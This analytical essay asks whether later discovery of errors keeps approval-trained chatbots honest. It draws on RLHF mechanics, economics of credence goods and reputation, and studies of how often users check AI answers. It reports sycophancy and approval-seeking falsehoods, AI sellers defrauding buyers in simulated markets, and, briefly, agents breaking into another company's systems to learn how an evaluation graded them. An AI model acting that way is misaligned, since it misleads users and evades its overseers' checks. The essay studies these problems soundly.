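# Whether later discovery of errors disciplines approval-optimized AI systems

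## What is the claim that later discovery keeps approval-trained AI honest?

The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude show people sample answers, record which ones people like, and train the model to give more answers like those. This training is a large part of why the chatbots are pleasant to use. But people sometimes like wrong answers, so it can also reward a model for sounding surer than it should, or for agreeing with what the user already believes, a habit researchers call *sycophancy*.

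One reply to this worry is that AI developers, like other businesses, lose their customers' trust when their advice turns out to be wrong. A customer who loses money on one answer trusts the next one less, so a developer that wants to keep its customers has reason to make its model accurate, even when raters initially favoured a less accurate answer. On this view, discovered errors exert *discipline*, meaning enough pressure to make wrong but pleasing answers a losing strategy in the long run for the model or its developer.

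### How a model learns from approval

An *approval signal* is any measure of whether a person liked an answer, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. An *approval-optimized AI* is a system trained to produce outputs that score highly on such signals. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three broad stages.

In the first, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. The developer collects a great many of these picks, but people are too slow to judge every practice answer that a model produces in training. So in the second stage the developer trains a separate *reward model* to predict what people would pick. The reward model takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The usual way of tying scores to choices is a formula from the statistics of paired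 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 3 points gives answer A about a 95% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted odds fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the third stage the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the main model towards the kind of answer that scored well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar outline of this last stage for ChatGPT, but there the score combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. ChatGPT is therefore not a pure case of an approval-optimized system, and how far it behaves like one depends on how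 much weight the score gives to what users like.

The formula contains no term for truth. Accuracy affects the score only through the person who compared the answers, and only as far as that person could see it. Three invented cases show how much this can matter:

- A programmer asks for a script. The script crashes within seconds of the first run.
- A taxpayer asks whether she may deduct the cost of a home office. The model wrongly tells her yes, and an auditor disallows the deduction two years later.
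- A man with a cold asks what to take. The model recommends a useless remedy, he takes it, and he feels better within days because colds end anyway. He never finds out.

Suppose that in each case 100 raters compare the wrong answer with a right one. (The vote counts are also made up.) With the script, raters can run both versions, and perhaps 95 of them choose the one that works. The reward model then learns to score the right answer about 2.9 points higher, and the third stage trains the AI strongly towards working code.

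In the tax question, by contrast, both answers cite a rule and read fluently, and raters judge them without waiting two years for an audit. If the raters cannot tell the answers apart, they split evenly and the two answers score the same. If the good news in the yes answer sways a few of them, so that 60% prefer it, the reward model learns a lead of about 0.4 points for the wrong answer. This effect is small, but training repeats it over many similar questions.

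A tax specialist on the rating team would catch the mistake at once, so the problem is who rates and how much they can check, not comparison itself. The cold is a harder case because extra time would not help the rater, who might return two weeks later, fully recovered, and approve of the remedy more strongly than before.

### The reply and its two channels

Defenders of the reply can accept all of this. They can say that raters don't know what a later audit will find, but the audit still happens, and a company that sells monthly subscriptions has to face the same customers afterward, unlike a swindler who can move to the next town. Not every error has to be discovered, either. A model tends to give similar advice to everyone who asks a similar question, so the same mistake about home offices ends up in thousands of tax returns, and auditors need to catch only some of them before the news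 spreads. Journalists and rival companies also have their own reasons to look for errors.

The argument is stronger than it first appears because neither the developer nor the model can know in advance which errors will be discovered. If pleasing people whenever it seems safe sometimes backfires badly, then being accurate everywhere may be the better policy. Training might also encourage this by itself, if a model penalized for careless code becomes more careful about tax questions too. Whether honesty is actually the better policy depends on how often errors are discovered, how soon, and whom people blame for them.

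Discovery can act on a model by two routes. In the first, the *training channel*, a discovered error lowers the score that the model is trained on. Somebody has to find the error and report it in a form that the developer records, the report has to reach the training data with the right answer attached, and the next round of training has to penalize similar answers. For the crashing script, all of this can happen almost at once, since a computer can run the code and return the failure as a score. For the home office, someone would have to connect an auditor's letter to a two-year-old conversation with a model that the developer may have since retired.

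In the *market channel*, a developer loses users or reputation over discovered errors and changes the model in response. This can happen without any individual error reaching the training data, as long as customers leave or a newspaper runs the story, and managers respond. But managers have to work out which behaviour drove the customers away, and they have some choice about the remedy. A developer that is losing customers over bad tax advice could improve the advice or, more quickly, add a disclaimer.

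Users often respond through only one of the two channels. They may give a thumbs-down but keep paying, which uses only the training channel, or cancel without giving feedback, which uses only the market channel. The two channels can also have opposite effects. Users' thumbs-up ratings probably helped make an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o model sycophantic, and public complaints then led OpenAI to withdraw it.

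People arguing about discipline tend to treat evidence for one channel, market pressure or training, as if it settled the other. If an experiment found that people trust a chatbot less after catching it in a mistake, that would be evidence of market pressure, but it wouldn't show whether the model ever received a lower score in training. Fast progress in coding, where tests can reveal errors within seconds, is evidence that the training channel works for errors of that kind, but it is little evidence about errors on tax questions and no evidence about errors on questions about colds.

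### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The most developed argument in this direction is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue more broadly that AI will change society about as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did, and that people and organisations will keep control of it. At the end of the essay's second part, they write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

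In context, the sentence makes a narrower claim than it seems to in isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI (auditing it, monitoring it, specifying its tasks) and that market forces will be the main cause. They have in mind an organisation that uses AI and bears the consequences of its mistakes. The passage does not deal with chatbots whose training rewards approval, and the remedy they foresee is more human control around the system rather than a more honest model. The argument fits an accounting firm that prepares returns with AI, because the firm is responsible for a bad return and so has reason to keep someone checking, but it fits a taxpayer alone with a chatbot much less well.

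In the third part of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor widen the claim. They hold that market forces will in many cases give companies enough incentive to prevent accidents, and that regulation should fill the gaps. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They add that no organisation would trust a system with important decisions before it had behaved well in smaller ones.

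They treat systems that optimize a badly chosen score similarly. Their example is a boat-racing program that learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. In open-ended real settings, they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous. That seems right for the boat, whose failure is obvious to anyone watching, but it is less reassuring for the tax answer, which looks effective to the person who asked for it.

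Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for the market channel is the self-driving car industry. Of four companies, Waymo had the most cautious reputation and the best safety results, and it led the market. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the final consequences were still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety at least partly explain these outcomes. Four companies make a small sample, and a regulator revoked Cruise's licence, so the case shows market and state pressure working together. It also concerns errors that nobody can overlook, because a crash happens at a known time and place and its likely cause is obvious.

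Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this discipline can fail because consumers find it hard to judge a product's safety. They list industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Their modern example is social media, where harm is extremely hard to attribute to the product and researchers still dispute the effects, so companies have suffered little of the reputational damage that follows a vehicle crash. They write that some future uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media. The crashing script is closer to transport and the cold remedy to social media. The tax deduction falls between them, because the harm is plain when it finally arrives, but by then the taxpayer may blame herself or the tax code.

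They also concede that market pressure can discourage checking. If a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, most of the benefit of automation disappears. The reviewer then starts approving decisions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins. For that reason, they prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

The business argument depends on AI errors being frequent and costly enough to hurt businesses. The pair's original essay gave the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not exist yet when a real prediction was due. Their later paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026), tested 15 models on measures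 such as whether an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, behaves the same way from one run to the next. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This supports the premise that unreliable AI is a real cost to business, but it casts some doubt on the conclusion, because developers might have been expected to fix unreliability faster if customers were punishing it hard. The tests cover models up to early 2026, and they measure failure at tasks, which is not quite the same as telling users pleasing falsehoods.

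Narayanan and Kapoor have restated their position several times, with some changes. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they emphasize that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy and use it, which gives individuals and institutions many chances to shape the result. Doctors, for instance, work under malpractice liability and professional codes that discourage careless use. They also acknowledge in the guide that some harmful effects of sycophancy surprised most observers. This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on the market to foresee harms, though it fits the idea that errors are eventually discovered.

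Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) made their larger concession a year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they write that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, which suggests that they no longer expect reputation alone to be enough. But they also think the episode supports their view, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. They leave open whether companies will change as a result.

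In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues more confidently that one big incident was enough to make companies watch their systems, even without a law. Four months without another big incident is weak evidence for that, and a break-in is about as conspicuous as an AI error can be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) do not repeat the claim about business sense. They call for a broad range of defences, in which *alignment* (getting AI systems to act as people intend) is one part and society's resilience to failures is central.

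The opposing worry is that approval training changes which errors are left to discover. Training makes mistakes rarer only if raters notice and penalize them, so the mistakes that remain may be ones that users are also slow to find. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a related fear among AI safety researchers, who expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly.

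## What would have to be true for discovery to be enough?

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer that its user likes. For the error to have consequences for the developer or the model, someone has to notice it and realise that it came from the chatbot. That person then has to take some action that gets recorded, such as filing a report or cancelling a subscription, soon enough to matter. The resulting loss also has to be larger than whatever the pleasing answer gained.

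### A rough inequality

One line can hold all of these conditions:

$$q \times a \times r \times D \times L > g$$

- $q$ is the chance that someone notices the error.
- $a$ is the chance that whoever notices it traces it to the AI's answer.
- $r$ is the chance that a traced error reaches the signal, meaning the training score or the developer's revenue.
- $D$ is a discount for delay: 1 if the loss comes at once, and closer to 0 the later it comes.
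- $L$ is the size of the loss when it comes.
- $g$ is what the pleasing answer gains immediately over an honest one.

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened, so the probabilities multiply. $L$ and $g$ have to be in the same unit, which is reward points in the training channel and money in the market channel. The inequality is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

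Suppose the loss is ten times the gain ($L = 10$, $g = 1$) and there is no delay ($D = 1$). If people notice one error in five, trace half of those to the AI, and get a tenth of the traced errors into the signal, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. That is less than the pleasing answer's gain of 1, so discovery does not discipline the system. If all three chances are 0.8 instead, the expected loss is 5.12, which is large enough to discipline it.

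When the loss is ten times the gain, the product of the three chances has to exceed 10%. If the chances are equal, each has to be above about 46%. Any single chance below 10% puts the product below 10% too, however high the other two are. So showing that users are good at catching mistakes, or that angry customers leave, isn't enough to defend the reply.

Here is how the three running examples might look, again with a loss of 10 and a gain of 1:

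| Error | Noticed ($q$) | Traced ($a$) | Reaches signal ($r$) | Delay ($D$) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing script | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Home-office deduction | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Cold remedy | 0 | any | any | any | 0 |

Discovery is easily sufficient for the script if the developer runs code during training or collects crash reports. For the tax answer, the loss from discovery would have to be 500 times the gain before honesty became the better strategy. For the cold remedy, no loss is large enough, because the user never learns that anything went wrong.

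On the tax case, the defender can again point out that many people get the same advice. With the numbers in the table, any one taxpayer has a 0.25% chance of noticing the error, tracing it and getting it into the signal. Among 1,000 taxpayers whose cases are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 92%. Discovery would then provide ample discipline if that one report were enough to warn the other 999 or make the developer fix the advice for everyone. A newspaper story might do that, but one thumbs-down among millions of ratings would not, unless someone at the company reads it and builds a test around it. Having more users doesn't help in the case of the cold remedy, because none of them has any chance of noticing the error.

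### Goods whose faults stay hidden

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated *search goods*, which buyers can judge before purchase, from *experience goods*, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect in the store, and wine, which one has to drink. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge cheaply even after using it.

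Repairs and medical care are the standard cases. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of brake shoes that a mechanic replaces too early. The new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver has no reason to complain. A patient may also blame a dentist who did nothing wrong, because a wisdom tooth that was sound at a checkup started to hurt soon afterward. Outcomes are therefore poor evidence of whether advice was good. In the inequality, bad advice that goes unnoticed lowers $q$, and blame that falls on honest sellers makes $a$ unreliable.

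A chatbot provides all three kinds of good through the same text box. A user can often judge the tone and layout of an answer on sight, and can run a script to learn whether it works. The cold remedy is a pure credence good. The tax answer is an experience good for the few people the tax authority audits and a credence good for everyone else. A chatbot may therefore earn a reputation from answers that users can judge, and users may then rely on that reputation when they can't judge the answer.

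Which category an answer falls into also depends on how much time or money it takes to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators succeeded early partly because people could check their output with almost no effort or expense. As AI systems take on longer tasks, the cost of producing the work falls faster than the cost of having a person verify it, and competition pushes companies to use the work unverified. If that is right, some experience goods are turning into credence goods. But AI can also make checking easier. A taxpayer can put the same question to a second chatbot in a minute, which helps as long as the two don't make the same mistake.

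Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, ask when a market for expert services deters fraud. Economists in this field usually model an expert who knows exactly what the customer needs and decides whether to exploit that knowledge. That assumption fits chatbots poorly, because a chatbot may have no better answer to conceal. A developer whose model hasn't learned the tax rule can't fix the problem by telling the model to be honest about the deduction. It can only improve the model or get it to express uncertainty, and expressing uncertainty may also lower approval.

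### When future profits deter cheating

The classic account of how reputation works is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They imagine firms that promise high quality, buyers who can't verify it before purchase, and no courts to enforce the promise. A firm can cheat by making the cheapest version and charging full price. Buyers then find out, tell one another at no cost, and never pay that firm for high quality again.

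Let $H$ be the profit that an honest firm makes in each period, $C$ the profit from a single period of cheating, and $i$ the interest rate per period. An endless run of honest profits is worth $H/i$ today, and one period of cheating is worth $C/(1+i)$. Honesty pays when

$$\frac{C}{H} < \frac{1+i}{i}$$

At an interest rate of 5%, a firm stays honest unless cheating for one period brings in more than 21 times the honest profit. At 50%, a rate that might apply to a company that badly needs cash now, the limit drops to 3 times.

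Klein and Leffler's main result is that perfect discovery is not enough to prevent cheating. In a perfectly competitive market, price falls to cost and $H$ is zero. A firm then has no future profits to lose, so it cheats even though every buyer will know by the next period. For discovery to deter cheating, buyers must also pay more than the product costs to make, a premium that Klein and Leffler compare to protection money. Spending that a firm can't recover if it loses its customers, such as spending on a brand, serves as a kind of collateral.

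Leading AI developers probably meet this condition better than most firms. They are well known and expect large future sales, and Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest because it has more to lose. A price war would weaken the discipline. So would a belief inside the company that the next year of competition decides everything, because the company would then discount later sales as if interest rates were very high.

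The model's other assumptions are harder to meet. It sets $q$, $a$ and $r$ in the inequality to 1, with a delay of one purchase period. Klein and Leffler say that if buyers share information imperfectly, or forget, or if uninformed newcomers keep arriving, cheating becomes more profitable and the premium has to rise. They also say that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the loss spreads over the whole industry and each firm has less reason to avoid it. A taxpayer who concludes that "AI is bad at taxes" punishes every developer a little, including any whose chatbot would have given the right answer.

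Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheating firm can't come back to the same industry under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies what happens when it can, using AI agents that sell services and take payments over a blockchain, where a new identity costs little. In the paper's model, an agent's business grows with its reputation and the length of its record. In each period the agent can carry on honestly, or steal a share of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also brings in more money to steal. Reputation is enough to keep the agent honest only if the value it would destroy by stealing, plus any direct cost of recovering, exceeds the immediate gain.

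Gatta and colleagues' worry applies only weakly to a company like OpenAI, which can't drop its name. It applies better to small apps that put their own brand on someone else's model, since an operator with bad reviews can close one app and open another. Large developers often replace their models, which can have a similar but milder effect. A user who found the old model unreliable may judge the new one afresh, perhaps with good reason, since it may be better.

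### Whether buyers punish what they can see

All of these models depend on buyers who stop buying. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested whether AI buyers do. Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round a buyer had either a minor or a major problem, with even odds, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and cured only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both. A cured buyer received 10 minus the price, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

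The markets ran for 16 rounds, and in some markets buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Buyers also learned their own payoff each round, so one who had paid and received nothing could work out that the treatment had failed. Sellers instructed to maximise their own income still chose the cheap treatment for almost every major problem, and once prices had come down, nearly all the buyers kept entering the market. Over the 16 rounds, the four buyers together earned 55 when they could recognise sellers and 160 when they couldn't, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

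Reputation worked better when the sellers had no explicit goal. Being able to recognise sellers then raised the buyers' total income from 103 to 184, and sellers planned to under-treat somewhat less often, though fraud remained common. Erlei and Meub conclude that dishonesty persisted because buyers, who looked mainly at the price, didn't enforce honesty. In the inequality, $q$ and $a$ were high for failed treatments and $r$ was close to zero. The buyers were AIs, and Erlei and Meub report that reputation helps more consistently in similar experiments with people. The result therefore applies more to people who delegate their shopping to an AI agent than to people who choose a chatbot themselves.

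*Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a similar simulation with used cars, in which some of the twelve sellers were fronts for a single swindler. Buyers' ratings clearly separated the fronts, whose scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, from honest sellers, whose scores stayed near the maximum. The AI buyers did not use this difference systematically. Even so, when nine of the twelve sellers were fronts, the fronts took only 10% to 17% of revenue. Buyers passed over more of the listings that looked suspicious, and bids fell to about six per time step, from about ten when only three sellers were fronts.

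Trade can also shrink because buyers have no ratings, as George Akerlof argued in a 1970 paper, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars hold them back and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Similarly, honest chatbot developers may go unrewarded even if nobody ever catches the dishonest ones. If accuracy costs money and users can't see it, a developer that pays for it has higher costs but no extra revenue.

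*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with people. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when few of the systems were bad and too much when many were, and they improved only slightly with practice. Showing them each system's accuracy score but not a second measure of quality helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The researchers designed the market so that participants could learn little about the next system from one bad experience. That is a reasonable model of an app store, but it understates what someone can learn by using the same chatbot every day.

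*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) treats AI advice as a credence good and looks at remedies that don't depend on discovery. In its one-shot markets, where reputation could play no part, AI sellers consistently planned to defraud buyers unless they were given other goals. Trade between AI sellers and AI buyers failed completely unless a liability rule obliged the seller to solve the buyer's problem. When human experts could delegate to an AI and buyers could see which goal the expert had given it, experts who chose a goal that included the buyer's welfare won most of the business. Buyers could judge the seller's aims in advance, so they didn't need to catch a bad treatment afterwards. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a credible statement of how much its training rewards user approval, and users would have to understand what that implied.

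### Checking that depends on the answer

The inequality simplifies in the defender's favour by treating $q$ as one number, as if people checked every answer equally often. In practice, someone who expects to be able to deduct her home office may accept a yes and look up a no. The chance of catching an error is then lowest when the wrong answer is the one she wanted.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models how a company would respond to this. A user has a prior belief about some quantity and asks an AI for an estimate. She doesn't know whether the AI is less precise on her topic than the company advertises. The company only wants her to believe that the AI is as precise as advertised, and gets nothing for agreeing with her. It fixes in advance a rule for turning the AI's best estimate into the answer she sees.

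Their first result is that honest reporting is never the company's best rule, whatever the pattern of checking. A precise source relies more on its own evidence and less on the user's prior, so its answers tend to land farther from what she expected. If she checks all answers at the same rate, a less precise AI does best to exaggerate in order to look precise. In their numerical example, the AI is much less precise than advertised. If the user checks a quarter of answers, the company's best rule is to stretch the distance from her prior by about 19%. More checking reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it. Putting the same values into their formula gives about 80% with no checks and 6% when she checks every answer.

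The result reverses if surprising answers attract more checks. Each check tends to expose the weaker AI, because even its honest estimates are farther from the truth. Answers close to the user's view become safer to give because they attract fewer checks. In a second version of the example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an unsurprising answer towards a quarter for a very surprising one. The company's best rule then pulls about 85% of the AI's estimates towards what the user already believed.

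This is a mathematical model, and it assumes a more calculating user than most people, one who knows the company's reporting rule and updates her beliefs perfectly. Encouragingly, the sycophancy fades as the AI's real precision approaches the advertised level. But the model still reveals a weakness in the argument from discovery. Cheng and Reshidi's company fears being found out and responds by avoiding checks. Pressure from discovery favours accuracy only if the company can't predict which answers people will check.

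### Low stakes and high stakes

Training adjusts a model only in response to scores that already exist, so it can't on its own foresee a scandal and act before it happens, as a company can. In a 2021 post called *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when this kind of correction after the fact is good enough.

He calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the world changes, the model may behave badly until it adapts, which it does because the developer keeps training it on the cases that come up. The damage in the meantime is small because no single decision matters much.

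Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions the model makes before training catches up with any given one, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the model's total shortfall, compared with a model that does what people want, to grow no faster than

$$\rho \, k \sqrt{T}$$

apart from a constant factor. Because of the square root, making 100 times as many decisions raises this limit only tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for simple learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano argues only that something similar is reasonable to expect.

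The delay $k$ matters as much as the size of each mistake. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people a day that they can deduct a home office, which costs each of them $500, and the first audit letters arrive after two years. By then it has given the answer 730,000 times, at a total cost of $365 million. Each mistake is small, but the situation isn't low-stakes in Christiano's sense, because so much damage happens before any correction can. With the crashing script, correction can come after a handful of failures.

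The argument also assumes a good objective. Christiano's proof sketch begins by supposing we can compute exactly how good each decision was. He doesn't believe we can, and notes that the best decision may depend on facts we get no feedback on for years. He would settle for a model that does as well as a well-intentioned one could expect to, given what is knowable at the time. He set aside sudden disasters to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, so the post doesn't support the idea that ordinary user feedback is good enough.

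If the objective is approval, retraining makes the model better at winning approval. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred the wrong tax answer, collecting a million more ratings from the same kind of people would only measure their preference more precisely. New feedback corrects the model if it contains information that the old feedback lacked, such as the auditor's decision. Christiano warns that even if every big change is slow, the world could go badly wrong in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand."

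High stakes add a separate problem, because even perfect feedback can come too late. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can safely combine two medicines, it reassures him, and the combination kills him. Even if his doctors identify the cause that day and the developer retrains the model that night, the correction can't save him. The doctors may also miss the cause and record a heart attack, in which case the next patient who asks gets the same answer.

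The inequality can hide this because $L$ is the developer's loss, not the user's. A death that nobody connects to the chatbot adds nothing to $L$. Legal liability would bring $L$ closer to the real harm in the cases that come to light, and fear of a lawsuit might lead a developer to have pharmacists test the model before release. The market channel would then be working in advance, but the testing would prevent deaths only from the drug combinations the pharmacists thought to try.

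Christiano's definition also excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If a system could do either, a single error that people missed could leave them unable to retrain it.

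## How often do users check AI answers and find the errors?

Some errors show themselves, as a crashing script does, and others come to light only if someone goes looking. Let $s$ be the chance that an error shows itself, $v$ the chance that the user checks the answer, and $d$ the chance that a check exposes the error. Then the chance that the user notices, which is the $q$ of the earlier inequality, is

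$$q = s + (1 - s) \times v \times d$$

Checking matters most for errors that users would never discover through experience. It hardly matters for the crashing script, where $s$ is nearly 1. For the cold remedy, $s$ is 0, and the earlier table also put $q$ at 0 because the man only waited to see whether he got better. But he could have looked the remedy up. If half the people in his position did, and half of those found the right answer, one in four would learn that the remedy was useless.

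### What the logs show

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025 to see what people do with them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that about 18% of the panel's Google searches produced a summary. Panelists clicked on one of the summary's cited sources in about 1% of their visits to these pages.

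Panelists also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, against 15% without one), and they were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26%, against 16%). These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the search and for each panelist's habits, but the data are observational, so they can't show that the summaries caused the drop in clicks.

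Google criticized the figures when they first appeared, in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the company said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that didn't represent search traffic. Google gives no click rate in the statement PPC Land quotes. People who let researchers track them may well be unusual, but Pew drew its panel from a sample of home addresses chosen to be as representative as possible. The true rate would also have to be many times higher for following the sources to be common.

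Pew's 1% figure is a good estimate of how often people follow a summary's sources, but it probably underestimates how often they check the answer. Someone who doubted a summary and typed a new search, or went straight to a site she trusted, would not be counted as having clicked on a source. Pew also counted clicks on only the first three cited links, and it reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some panelists may have seen something different in March. Many searches also need no check, because little depends on the answer.

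Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates ask nine AI systems questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and rate the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT's sources attracted the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered the mouse over about 22%. Their satisfaction stayed mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose sources the researchers had graded as poor. Twelve students are too few to establish a rate for other users, and students who already knew an answer didn't need a source. But because these students had been asked to judge accuracy, their low click rate makes it harder to explain Pew's 1% entirely by idle searches.

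Users sometimes check an answer by asking the chatbot itself, which leaves a record in the conversation. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. A Claude model screened each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as skilful use. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%.

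Users checked facts less often when Claude produced an *artifact*, meaning a piece of work such as code, a document or an app. They did so in 5.5% of these conversations and 9.2% of the others, a relative drop of about 40%. Anthropic suggests that people may assume polished work is finished, that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as a screen design, or that users may test artifacts elsewhere. The explanation matters because a programmer who runs the code instead of asking about it loses nothing, whereas a manager who forwards a polished report without reading it closely misses one of the few chances to catch a mistake. Anthropic can't distinguish these two cases from its data.

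Biswas and Lin (2026) found a higher rate in a much larger study, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. They collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, most of them from ChatGPT and its main competitors. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to something checkable, and in 28.7% of those the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it.

The definition explains part of the difference from Anthropic's figures. A message as brief as "Are you sure?" counts as checking, and any correction counts as a challenge, whether or not the user was right. The sample also contains only answers that users replied to, so it leaves out people who accepted the answer without replying and people who left to look it up. Nearly two thirds of the pairs came from conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, which they may do more often when a chatbot has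 said something odd. An AI model labelled the pairs. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample labelled as checking and 92% of a sample labelled as challenging, but Biswas and Lin don't know how many checks the model missed.

In their data, about 32% of the checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. To verify an answer without one, a user had to search from scratch or ask the same system that had produced it.

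### Who checks, and whether it helps

An experiment can show whether people check the answers that need checking, which logs of everyday use can't do because they rarely record which answers were wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong, in random order. Participants could open a web search with a button beside the chatbot or use any other source, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

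For any one question, a little over 60% of participants opened at least one other page. That is far higher than any rate in the logs, as expected when people are paid for accuracy and have a search button in front of them. Most participants either visited ordinary websites for every question or never did. Excluding other chatbots and AI summaries, 82 visited them for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some.

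Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answers. Participants had no way of knowing which answers were wrong, so their checking did not target the errors. They did open ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. The strongest predictor of checking was general trust in chatbots, and people with more trust were much less likely to look elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude that people brought with them, but they measured it after the task, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making an error.

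The experiment also helps interpret Pew's 1%. The chatbot gave links with its answers, but only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened were ones it had linked to. People who check answers seem to prefer their own searches to the chatbot's links, so a count of source clicks misses nearly all the people who check.

Checking helped surprisingly little. Judging by the coefficients Yazan and colleagues report, a typical participant had a 70% to 75% chance of answering correctly when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the chance was 15% to 23%, depending on the statistical model. Guessing at random among the four options would have given a 25% chance.

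Opening more ordinary web pages had no detectable relation to accuracy, whether the first chatbot was right or wrong. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a strategy. But the benefit appeared when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting other AI tools made no detectable difference. This evidence suggests that a second chatbot would help the taxpayer confirm a correct answer more than it would help her detect a wrong one.

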